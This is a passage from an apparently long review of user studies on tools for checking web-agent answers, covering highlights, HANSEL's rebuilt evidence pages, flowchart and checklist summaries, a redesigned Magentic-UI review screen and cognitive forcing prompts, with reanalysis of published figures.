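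Highlighting a phrase doesn't help with a claim such as "the car park is opposite the hall", which the user has to check on a map. For such claims, the extension sends a screenshot to the model, which returns up to five shapes, such as boxes and arrows, and the extension draws them on the screenshot. The Microsoft participant wanted something similar for maps.

The PageGuide experiment had 92 students, who each judged eight answers, four with highlights and four without. Again, half of the answers were wrong.

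| Share of answers judged correctly | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| *HoT*, right answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| *HoT*, wrong answers | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| *PageGuide*, right answers | 71% | 86% |
| *PageGuide*, wrong answers | 60% | 70% |

Highlights helped people accept right answers in both experiments. In *HoT*, they also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and the average time fell from 62 to 47 seconds. In *PageGuide*, highlights made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The average time there fell only from 73 to 67 seconds, and people took about as long over wrong answers as they did without highlights.

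The difference may come from what the highlights pointed to. The coloured facts in *HoT* came from the question, so they could all be correct even if the reasoning that connected them was wrong. In *PageGuide*, a highlight took users to the web page, where they could check the claim. If this explanation is right, a highlight on "Highland Park" would help people catch the error in the flat search, while one on the rent might make the wrong answer more convincing. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and neither tested this directly.

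Half of the tasks in *PageGuide* asked about a single long page, and the other half about a run across several pages. On the multi-page tasks, the comparison version left out the screenshots and evidence, so people had less to check with. The single-page tasks are a fairer test of highlighting, and accuracy on those rose from 53 to 62 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since half of the answers were wrong.

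Poor highlights probably held the students back. On the single-page tasks, 70 per cent of the evidence the model picked matched what human labellers had marked, and the model found 60 per cent of what they had marked. On the multi-page tasks, the figures were 47 and 53 per cent.

### Rebuilding the pages behind an answer

A screenshot can show that the agent searched in the wrong place, but not what it would have found in the right one. *HANSEL* describes a prototype that puts the highlights on a working web page instead, so the user can correct the search and see the new results. The software builds these pages from the log of a finished run:

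1. It converts the log into a standard form. Different agent programs store their logs in different ways, so HANSEL rewrites each run *T* as a sequence of steps, *T* = ⟨*s*₁, …, *sₙ*⟩, where each step is *sᵢ* = (*oᵢ*, *rᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *uᵢ*). The observation *o* is what the agent received from the page, including the result of its previous action. The reasoning *r* is what it wrote about its situation, the action *a* is what it did, and *u* is the address of the page where it did it.
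2. It groups the steps into pages by address, as the researchers did when they labelled runs by hand. If the agent leaves and comes back later, the second visit counts as a new page.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4, selects the evidence. It receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the grouped steps. It picks the pages that a person would need in order to trace or check the answer, gives each a short title and description, and copies out the exact words to highlight, such as a search term, a chosen filter or a price.
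4. HANSEL opens each selected page in a browser inside its own window. It then replays the agent's actions, such as clicks, scrolling and filter choices, to bring the page to the state that the agent reached.
5. It highlights the selected words in red on the live page.

The instructions in step 3 tell the model to leave out abandoned plans, blocked pages and repeated information. When the agent sets several filters one after another, the model should keep only the final state that shows them all.

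The instructions also state that "Evidence does not need to establish that the final answer is correct." A model that looked only for support might highlight the flat's rent and skip the search that led to it. HANSEL is meant to show how the agent reached its answer, including any mistake that the answer depends on.

In the flat search, the agent took 14 steps across six pages and returned a flat at 10 Ferris Street. HANSEL reduces this to three evidence pages. On the search results page, the user sees that the location is wrong and changes it to Detroit. The student filter and price sorting stay in place, so the user doesn't have to set up the search again.

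HANSEL can also be useful when it has no evidence to show. The agent answered the question about the wheelchair-accessible bar near the Mummers Museum from memory, so HANSEL would have no evidence pages to display. A user would see immediately that the answer had no source, without having to look for the admission in the agent's reasoning.

A live page also has disadvantages. Rents change and flats disappear, so the user may not see what the agent saw, whereas a screenshot preserves the original page. Replaying searches and filters is harmless, but a review tool should not repeat a purchase. For tasks that end in a booking, a screenshot of the confirmation page would probably be safer.

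### How well the model selected evidence

To test the selection step, *HANSEL* compared the model's choices with the researchers' own labels for the same 96 runs they had used to measure how much of a run matters. Precision is the share of the model's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the labelled evidence that it found:

precision = correct choices / all the model's choices

recall = correct choices / all labelled evidence

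The agents visited 497 pages. The researchers labelled 211 of these as evidence, and the model selected 227. Its precision was 0.802 and its recall 0.863, so about 182 of its choices were right, about 45 were unnecessary, and it missed about 29 evidence pages.

Leaving out a page the user needs is worse than including an unnecessary one, because the missing page may be the one that shows the error, while an unnecessary page only takes some time to read. About one in seven of the pages a person would need is missing, and a user who sees a tidy set of evidence has little reason to suspect a gap.

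The researchers also checked all 532 pieces of text the model chose to highlight. They counted a piece as valid if it was visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Of the 532, 446 were valid, a precision of 0.838. They did not measure recall for the highlights, so the results do not show how often the model picked the right page but failed to mark the important part.

They found that two types of error caused the wrong choices. Sometimes the model selected pages that related to the task but did not contribute to the answer. At other times it mistook reasoning in the log for page content and selected words that were not visible on the page. The second type is more worrying because it presents the agent's thoughts as if they came from a website, though a user could catch it by searching for the words on the live page.

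These scores may be somewhat too high, because the model's instructions closely follow the researchers' labelling rules and the same runs had already informed the design. Scores could be lower with other agents and websites.

### Testing HANSEL with users

Fourteen people from a large research university tried *HANSEL*. All had used conversational AI tools, but eight said they did not use the agent mode. Each worked on eight tasks, switching between HANSEL and a comparison screen that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both screens included the step-by-step log.

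The agent's answer was wrong in four of the eight tasks. In two, it filtered or sorted incorrectly, for example by failing to pick the discussion with the most replies. In the other two, it misjudged what was on the page or searched in the wrong place, as in the Detroit task. Participants had five minutes per task and could use other websites. They had to submit the correct answer, not just notice a mistake. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

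| Measure | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct results, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct results when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct results when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Effort on correctly completed tasks, out of 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |

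The time saving is the strongest result. It was about the same when the researchers included tasks that people got wrong, so it did not come from counting only the correct ones. Session recordings show that participants with source links often repeated the agent's search in a separate browser, sometimes copying its filters one by one from the log, which may explain the extra time. With source links, only 2 of the 42 correct results came from people who never left the interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

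The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. It was four results out of 56, or two out of 28 when the agent was wrong, which could easily be chance. Even with HANSEL, participants ended up with a wrong result in nine of the 28 cases where the agent's answer was wrong. Some of them may have spotted the problem but failed to fix it in time.

Participants' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Some used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the kind of actions they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were right. In the flat search, for example, someone could see that the agent had entered a location, chosen a filter and sorted by price, but not read which location it had entered.

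### What people liked and how they looked through the pages

Participants rated the highlights the most useful feature, at 4.79 out of 5. Being able to use the evidence pages directly scored 4.64, and the titled evidence pages scored 4.43. The step-by-step log scored 3.36 and the source links 3.14. In interviews, ten of the fourteen said the highlights directed them to the relevant part of a page. One, whose first language was not English, said reading or translating the page would take longer without them. Another complained that red highlights did not stand out on Reddit, where much of the page is red.

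*HANSEL* offers two layouts. The grid shows several evidence pages side by side, each with its title, which gives an overview of the agent's route. The carousel shows one larger page at a time, next to a timeline. Of fourteen participants, eight used only the grid and three relied mainly on the carousel, including two who never opened the grid. The grid pages are small, and participants enlarged a page after 81 per cent of their visits to the grid. One participant preferred the carousel because it put the pages in order for review. It makes sense to offer both layouts because participants' habits differed so much.

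The test conditions may have affected these results. Participants operated the software by remote control through a video call, which can blur the picture and add delays. Six said the embedded pages were too small to read, and two of them blamed the call. A researcher was present throughout and had asked for correct answers, so people may have checked more carefully than they would at home. Each person attended only one session, so it is unknown whether they would keep inspecting the pages once the agent had been right many times.

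The test also changed several things at once. HANSEL selected the pages, restored their settings, highlighted them and let people use them, while the comparison screen did none of this. People rated the highlights highly, but the restored filters could account for as much of the time saved. Eight tasks are too few to show how well people do when the model leaves out the page that contains the agent's mistake.

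## Flow diagrams compared with cited summaries and checklists

A summary can save the user from reading the long record if it keeps the details that would reveal a mistake. One Magentic-UI participant had asked for a flow diagram of the agent's steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made such diagrams and compared them with two other summaries of finished runs, a short cited account and a checklist. People recognised the fewest wrong answers with the diagrams, but the study was too small and uneven to show that the diagrams caused this.

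### Three ways to summarise a run

- Flowchart shows the process. Each box is an important action, and arrows give the order. A larger box around several small ones marks a repeated job, such as looking up the reviews of six different hikes.
- Citation is a short written account of the answer, the reasons for it and the route the agent took. The user can click on underlined names and actions to see the screenshots behind them.
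- Specification compares the result with the request and mostly leaves out the process. Its requirements form a checklist that somebody could write before the run. For a Friday train fare, one requirement would be that the search covers only Friday's trains. Its assumptions are choices that are hard to foresee, such as that a family buying museum membership doesn't want to bring guests.

Suppose the agent has answered the aquarium question with non-resident prices and a youth price that it estimated. The three summaries might look like this:

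| Summary | What the user would see | What would reveal the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Open ticket page → get ticket prices → get membership price → calculate saving | A box that says "estimate youth price"; no box for residency, because the agent took no action on it |
| Citation | "Annual passes would save the family money. The agent used prices from the Seattle Aquarium and multiplied the cost of a visit by four." | Extra words saying that one price was an estimate and the others were for non-residents |
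| Specification | Requirements: two adults and two children ✓, four visits ✓, membership price ✓, youth price (no tick). Assumptions: not Washington residents, same ticket price on every visit, no guests | The missing tick and the first assumption |

The checklist can easily show a choice the agent made by doing nothing. However, in the version people tested, a missing tick could mean either that the agent had found no information or that it had got the requirement wrong.

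A tick could also be false, because the researchers made all the summaries by hand and based them on the agent's own record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) puts the question of what a summary contains before the question of how people read it. No layout can help a reader who looks only at a summary that repeats a false claim.

### Nine finished tasks

The twelve participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Eight had taken part in the earlier Magentic-UI sessions. The runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

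Each summary had its own three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. The researchers randomised the order of summaries and tasks. Participants saw the summary on the left, its screenshots in the middle and the full Magentic-UI trace on the right. They then said whether the answer was correct, choosing "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm".

The counts below were calculated from the published percentages. The last two rows use participants' rankings of the three summaries and the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

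| Measure | Flowchart | Citation | Specification | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39.1%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | – |
| Accuracy on right answers | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 10 of 12 (83.3%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | – |
| Average time, wrong answers | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds | – |
| Average time, right answers | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds | – |
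| Average time, all answers | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds | – |
| Average rank for preference (12 people) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 | 3.00 |
| Average rank for expected help in checking (8 people) | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

People liked the full trace least, but because of its detail they expected it to help them most, though only by a small margin. Three of the eight people ranked it first for checking, and three others ranked Specification first. Nobody in this study had to check an answer with the trace alone, so the ranking only reflects how useful people thought it would be.

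Two people liked Flowchart best and four liked it least. One critic said it felt unnecessary and required them to "wire my brain to think in a different way". Five people liked Specification best, but two ranked it last.

None of the summaries made checking quick. Before each task, participants estimated how long doing it by hand would take. For the Specification tasks, estimates averaged 7.1 minutes, while checking took 8.7. This comparison is rough because the checking time included thinking aloud and typing an explanation, and the estimates stopped at "10+" minutes. The reported times also imply about 63 minutes of checking per person, although the whole session, including a demonstration and an interview, reportedly lasted an hour.

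### A reasonable route to a wrong answer

Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that showing the overall process encourages this kind of overreliance, because it can hide how badly the agent carried out a single step.

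In the aquarium question, for example, if the agent guesses the youth price, its method is still right, so the diagram can look exactly as it would for a correct answer. A user who compares the diagram with how they would have done the task finds a match, and may think they have checked the answer. One participant said that Flowchart was not enough to find errors "unless there is like a step where the overall assumption is incorrect".

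The people who accepted answers in *HANSEL* after seeing the actions they expected seem to have reasoned the same way. They had no flow diagram, so the habit doesn't depend on one. The Microsoft participants could also follow the process in the Citation text and the full trace, and the researchers don't say how many of the remarks about a reasonable process were about Flowchart. The remarks are good evidence that people make this mistake, but much weaker evidence that diagrams make it more common.

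### Errors that the process revealed

Six participants, including some who had been misled by a reasonable process, also used the process to find errors or gaps. One of the Flowchart tasks asked for hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the agent's answer because the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. The participant explained that "the flow of making decisions was missing a criteria."

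A flow diagram works well for catching this kind of error because a missing step leaves a visible gap, at least for someone who knows which steps to expect. Another participant said they would double-check whenever the agent's path differed from their own.

Some people felt lost without seeing the process. One said that in Specification the "context is very torn apart", and another did not know how to combine its separate items into a decision. Three people had trouble finding their place in the Citation text. One of them explained that an early error makes every later step unreliable, which is hard to see if the text presents the steps out of order.

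Participants went back to the full trace to understand the process eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. This partly explains why Specification took longest, and may help explain its higher accuracy. If the checklist was so confusing that people went back to the trace, they may have found errors there that they would have missed with a smoother summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly suggest that distance from the process might make people think harder.

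### How much the tasks could explain

Because each summary had its own tasks, a difference between summaries could simply be a difference between tasks. These are the six tasks with wrong answers:

| Summary | Task | Agent's answer | Correct answer | Did "insufficient" count as right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Highly rated Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children | Two trails, one of them correct | Four trails | Yes |
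| Flowchart | Link to the dog genome files that were newest in May 2020 | A page in one genome database | A folder in another | No |
| Citation | Paintball within a ten-minute walk of a karting track in Cologne | None | One place | Yes |
| Citation | Ted Danson's worst-rated series on Amazon Prime Video with more than one season | *Mr. Mayor* | *CSI: Cyber* | Yes |
| Specification | Gyms near Tompkins Square Park with classes before 7am | None | Three gyms | Yes |
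| Specification | Gyms within five miles of the Mothman Museum in West Virginia | Five gyms | Two of those five | No |

Many people would doubt the answer that no gym near a park in the middle of New York offered an early class, even before they opened a summary. Most people would have no such reason to doubt a link to a dog genome. Specification may have done better partly because one of its errors was easier to suspect. Accuracy for each task would help to test this, but the published results include it only for each summary.

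How long people took also seems to have depended a lot on the task. With the Citation format, they averaged 294 seconds on the wrong answers and 574 seconds on the right one, a link to beluga whale genome data.

The scoring rule also complicates the comparison. The researchers had planned to score every judgement as right or wrong, but during the study they realised that "insufficient information" was a valid response to some tasks. The first author identified these tasks before analysing the results. The rule applied to one of the two wrong answers for both Flowchart and Specification, so it does not obviously favour either, but it applied to both wrong answers for Citation, which may have raised that score.

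On the dog genome task, a response of "insufficient information" counted as a mistake even though the participant had not accepted the agent's answer, so the 14 failures with Flowchart may not all reflect overreliance.

The gap between Flowchart and Specification was only six judgements. If the summaries were equally good and every judgement were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because most participants contributed two judgements to each score and each score rests on two tasks. These results are a reason to be wary of flow diagrams, but not to rule them out.

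### A flow diagram that worked better

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave each of 125 students ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw one of four formats: plain text, text in highlighted steps, lines resembling computer code, or a flow diagram.

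| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Flow diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first measure is a weak test because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent. Identifying the faulty step is a better test, and students did clearly better on it with the diagram than with plain text.

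Students were not significantly more accurate with the diagram than with the other two interactive formats. All three formats placed the problem beside the solution, summarised it, used matching colours for each quantity and let students move through the solution with playback buttons. These shared features may account for much of the improvement over plain text.

Zhou and colleagues' diagrams also contained everything needed to check them. The boxes held the quantities themselves, and the lines between them represented the calculations. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A diagram can show a width of 5 feet and a length of 10 feet leading to an area of 50 square feet. If it gave the width as 6 feet, a student could find the error from the question alone.

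A web agent's diagram can also show the quantities, and a box labelled "youth ticket: 20 dollars" is more useful than one labelled "get ticket prices". As with the agent's code, though, the user can check the calculation but not whether the price is a guess.

### Diagrams for people who build agents

Many other diagrams of agent runs exist, but *HANSEL* points out that most such displays are for AI developers who need to find out why a run failed. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) turns a coding agent's run into a graph of reasoning, tool use, decisions and errors, and highlights the points of failure. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) diagrams how one error leads to another. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) displays a model's written reasoning, with wrong steps in red and arcs connecting them to the later steps they affected.

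Unlike Flowchart, these diagrams mark where something went wrong. But if the software misses an error, such as an estimated ticket price, the user sees a diagram with no red in it, which could be more reassuring than a diagram that never marks errors.

The people who test such tools also start from a different position. In the first part of the user study in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), six graduate students and research scientists, most with experience of developing agents, summarised the errors in two failed agent runs. In the main part, developers had 30 minutes to debug a single failing run.

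These participants knew there was an error and had to find it. Someone who receives an answer about aquarium passes doesn't know whether it contains an error, and is unlikely to spend half an hour looking for one. A diagram could help developers find a known error and still lead an ordinary user to accept a wrong answer.

### An overview that opens into detail

The participants in the three-summary study wanted an overview they could scan quickly, with easy access to the details. Three people wanted more detail in the Flowchart, but two found it hard to scan when the task was complex, so just adding more boxes would not meet both needs.

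Some developer tools deal with this by letting the user open up each step to see the detail. *MyAG* (2026) shows a run as a tree, and clicking a step opens the information about it. *NormCode Canvas* (2026) lets the user select part of a diagram and see the exact data that passed between its steps. In the aquarium task, this would show which youth price entered the calculation, though the user would still have to ask where it came from.

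The Microsoft participants had similar ideas. One wanted the summary built into the full trace, and three wanted to search the trace by asking questions in ordinary language. Another worried that such questions would add another source of misunderstanding. When asked to describe their ideal system, three people combined two of the summaries, each choosing a different pair, and four wanted the format to depend on the task.

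Participants also wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and where its information came from. One person ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find, while the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". Five participants were concerned that the agent had relied on AI-generated summaries in search results, and six that it had relied on the titles of websites it had not opened. A box labelled "search for ticket prices" doesn't show whether the agent opened a website or relied on a summary or title, unless the box also names the source.

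Six people praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing a flow diagram that includes assumptions. In the aquarium task, the box for ticket prices could include the note "non-resident prices; youth price estimated". The user would then see both problems at the step where they arose, without matching a separate checklist to the steps. They would also be less likely to mistake a sensible series of steps for a correct answer. However, the person or system drawing the diagram would first have to recognise that the agent had made those choices.

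## Whether a better review screen helps people catch errors

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist, which had done best in their test of three summaries, to the full record of the run. When participants caught an error, they caught it faster with this new screen. But they don't seem to have caught more errors, and they felt more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

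### The redesigned screen

The screen keeps the whole Magentic-UI trace, including its text and screenshots. Below the trace, it shows the agent's answer, a short summary of the agent's steps with citations, and two lists.

One list gives the task's requirements. A green tick means the agent met the requirement according to its own record, a yellow question mark means the record doesn't show whether it did, and a red cross means something in the record contradicts the requirement. The earlier checklist left the box empty for both unclear and contradicted requirements.

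The other list gives the agent's assumptions. For example, in a question about the dog genome, the agent had a choice of breeds and picked the most common one. One participant said they would have had to read a lot to find such a choice on the ordinary screen.

Every requirement and assumption has a brief explanation and icons for the pictures, text or code that support it. Clicking an icon scrolls the trace to the right passage and screenshot and highlights both. Clicking a highlighted sentence shows which requirement it supports.

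The ordinary screen had the same trace, the agent's final summary and Magentic-UI's usual links from actions to screenshots. Both screens had a magnifying tool, and neither had a live browser or a chat.

### Twelve people and eight answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited twelve people who had not taken part in the earlier studies. Like the earlier participants, they worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Each person used each screen to judge four answers, two right and two wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the screens and which tasks went with each screen.

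The answers came from real Magentic-UI runs with GPT-5. These were the four wrong ones:

| Task | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity emerging-markets fund with no transaction fee that rose least from May 2019 to May 2024 | FEDDX | FPADX |
| Highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours on Fandango at Home | None | *Nosferatu the Vampyre* |
| Apple directors who held no top executive post at their companies when they joined the board | Susan Wagner | Susan Wagner, Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar |
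| Saving from annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art for four adults and a student, with five visits | $195 | $265 |

As in the three-summary study, the researchers made the markings by hand from the agent's own record, so a green tick could be false. Even an accurate tick might not help people catch an error. For example, a tick beside Susan Wagner's name would correctly mark her as an Apple director but would not show that two other directors are missing from the list.

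For each answer, participants said whether it was correct, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and explained their decision. They could use a browser freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they could continue.

### What changed with the new screen

Hedges' g expresses the difference between the two screens in standard deviations. About 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value for time means people were faster with the new screen. If the 95 per cent interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

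| Measure | Ordinary screen | New screen | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, errors missed | 252 seconds | 234 seconds | −0.20 | −1.12 to 0.67 |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
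| Confidence, errors caught | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new screen did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Accuracy did rise from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, which might mean that people caught a few more errors. The published table has enough data to check this.

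### Counting the errors people caught

The following counts are arithmetic from the published averages. The paper does not list them.

1. Twelve people judged four answers with each screen, which makes 48 judgements per screen: 24 of right answers and 24 of wrong ones.
2. An accuracy of 72.92 per cent means 35 correct judgements out of 48, and 77.08 per cent means 37.
3. For the new screen, the table has no entry for right answers that people rejected. They therefore accepted all 24, and the other 37 − 24 = 13 correct judgements must be wrong answers that they caught.
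4. For the ordinary screen, the rejected right answers have an average confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, give exactly these figures. People therefore accepted 22 right answers and caught 35 − 22 = 13 wrong ones.

| Judgement | Ordinary screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
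| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The other averages fit these counts. With the ordinary screen, for instance, the 11 missed errors have an average confidence of 3.64, which is 40 ÷ 11. The times also fit, since (13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 2 × 151.31 + 22 × 208.39) ÷ 48 = 232.87 seconds, the published average for all answers.

The whole gain in accuracy therefore comes from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary screen. One of these people was "not at all" confident and the other was "slightly" confident, so both were close to guessing. If the screens were equally good, both rejections would happen with the same screen about half the time.

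People caught 54 per cent of the wrong answers with each screen, so the study provides no evidence that the new screen helps. It can't rule out a benefit either. If the judgements were independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from 28 percentage points worse to 28 better.

The result for speed is more encouraging but also uncertain. When people caught an error, they took 41 seconds less on average with the new screen, or about 15 per cent, but the interval includes zero. They may also have caught different errors with each screen. If the 13 they caught with the new screen included more easy ones, the average would fall even if the screen saved no time on any particular task.

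Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this may have hidden a difference in accuracy. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. They would then depend more on the review screen, which could help or hurt their accuracy.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

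With the ordinary screen, participants were less confident on average when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new screen, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones. A user who rechecked the answers they felt least sure about would have had a reasonable chance of finding their mistakes with the ordinary screen, but not with the new one.

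This comparison rests on only 11 missed errors with each screen. Its interval, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and the other eight intervals in the published table all include zero. One such result among nine could well be chance. But *HANSEL* also raised people's confidence without significantly improving their accuracy, which is another sign of the problem.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks were the cause. A column of ticks is easy to see and looks like the result of a check, but these ticks only repeated what the agent had recorded. One participant noticed this and said of the screen, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". The researchers had added the ticks to make the list easier to scan, and that may have encouraged people to scan it and move on.

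The visible evidence may also have reassured people. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Judging an answer with the new screen took nearly four minutes on average, so checking may not have been easy enough.

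A third possibility is that people judged the lists instead of the answer. One participant said the plan and requirements made sense, added "The assumptions make sense to me as well", and concluded that the results were correct. But a sensible list of requirements only shows what the agent should have done. Participants cited a reasonable process less often than in the three-summary study as their reason for accepting a wrong answer, so the new screen may have reduced that habit while giving people other reasons to feel sure.

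The study cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who used the new screen saw the ticks, evidence and lists together. A simple test of the researchers' suspicion would be a version with the same links but no ticks.

### Activity that could not reveal the error

People might also have felt more confident because they had checked more. All twelve participants used the text trace at some point, compared with half in the three-summary study. Besides the arithmetic, four people checked whether the screenshots matched the text, but such checks could not reveal errors elsewhere.

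Dissanayake and colleagues recorded this kind of checking in much more detail in an experiment where programmers worked with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks: two with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a hidden defect. The code for every task had to pass a basic automatic test, but the researchers told participants that passing it did not guarantee the code was right. Participants could read, edit and run the code or question the agent.

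In one task, the agent had to total each customer's charges and subtract refunds. A hidden defect made the program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, even though cancellations were part of the task. A participant could reveal it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total would not be zero, as it should be.

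The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a recorded outcome:

| What participants did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39 per cent). In 23 tasks, their extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they produced the evidence they needed but did not understand it.

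Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had fixed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Asking reviewers what they checked might therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are.

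After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first round. More of them recognised the defect, although they checked about as often, going beyond the required test in about 92 per cent of tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but they had also had more practice.

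A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the tasks in the second order, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people may be less careful when reviewing an agent that is usually right.

The programming tasks differ from reviewing a web agent because they were short, had planted defects, and let participants run a test whenever they liked. Still, the Apple question poses a similar problem. A reviewer could spend a lot of effort opening every screenshot about Susan Wagner, but would have to look at the other directors to see that the answer is incomplete. The new screen makes it quicker to check what the agent found, but does much less to help a person decide what else the agent should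 have looked for.

### Asking for a judgement first

A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice. It might hide the advice until they have given their own answer, or ask them to consider how the advice could be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding one to their screen. For the Apple question, the ticks could stay hidden until the user has said which directors the agent needed to examine.

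According to *AI Watchdog*, such interruptions have reduced automatic acceptance in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. But among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions of these interruptions failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The closest test to a web agent's checklist comes from Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use, then went through one of four conditions:

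- An assumptions prompt asked them to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed.
- A what-if prompt asked them to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A combined version gave them both prompts.
- The control group had only a button to proceed.

They then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

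Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. The group given that prompt accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, which accepted the most. It didn't differ significantly from the control group, so the comparison doesn't establish that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt. Participants still found the what-if prompt more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on what people like.

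A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks conflicts with the raw figures. In the raw figures, the group given the assumptions prompt was more accurate than the control group, but in the adjusted analysis its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45). The raw figures also show people doing worse on tasks with planted errors, while the adjusted analysis shows them doing better. Accuracy may have been coded backwards in the adjusted analysis, in which case its result would also favour the prompt.

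The idea still seems worth testing on a web agent. Someone who has to work out what the agent assumed about the family may be more likely to notice that the assumption is wrong than someone who just reads the line "not Washington residents", which takes less thought. The prompt would have to concern a choice that matters, though, or it would only add another generic check.

### Showing how uncertain the agent is

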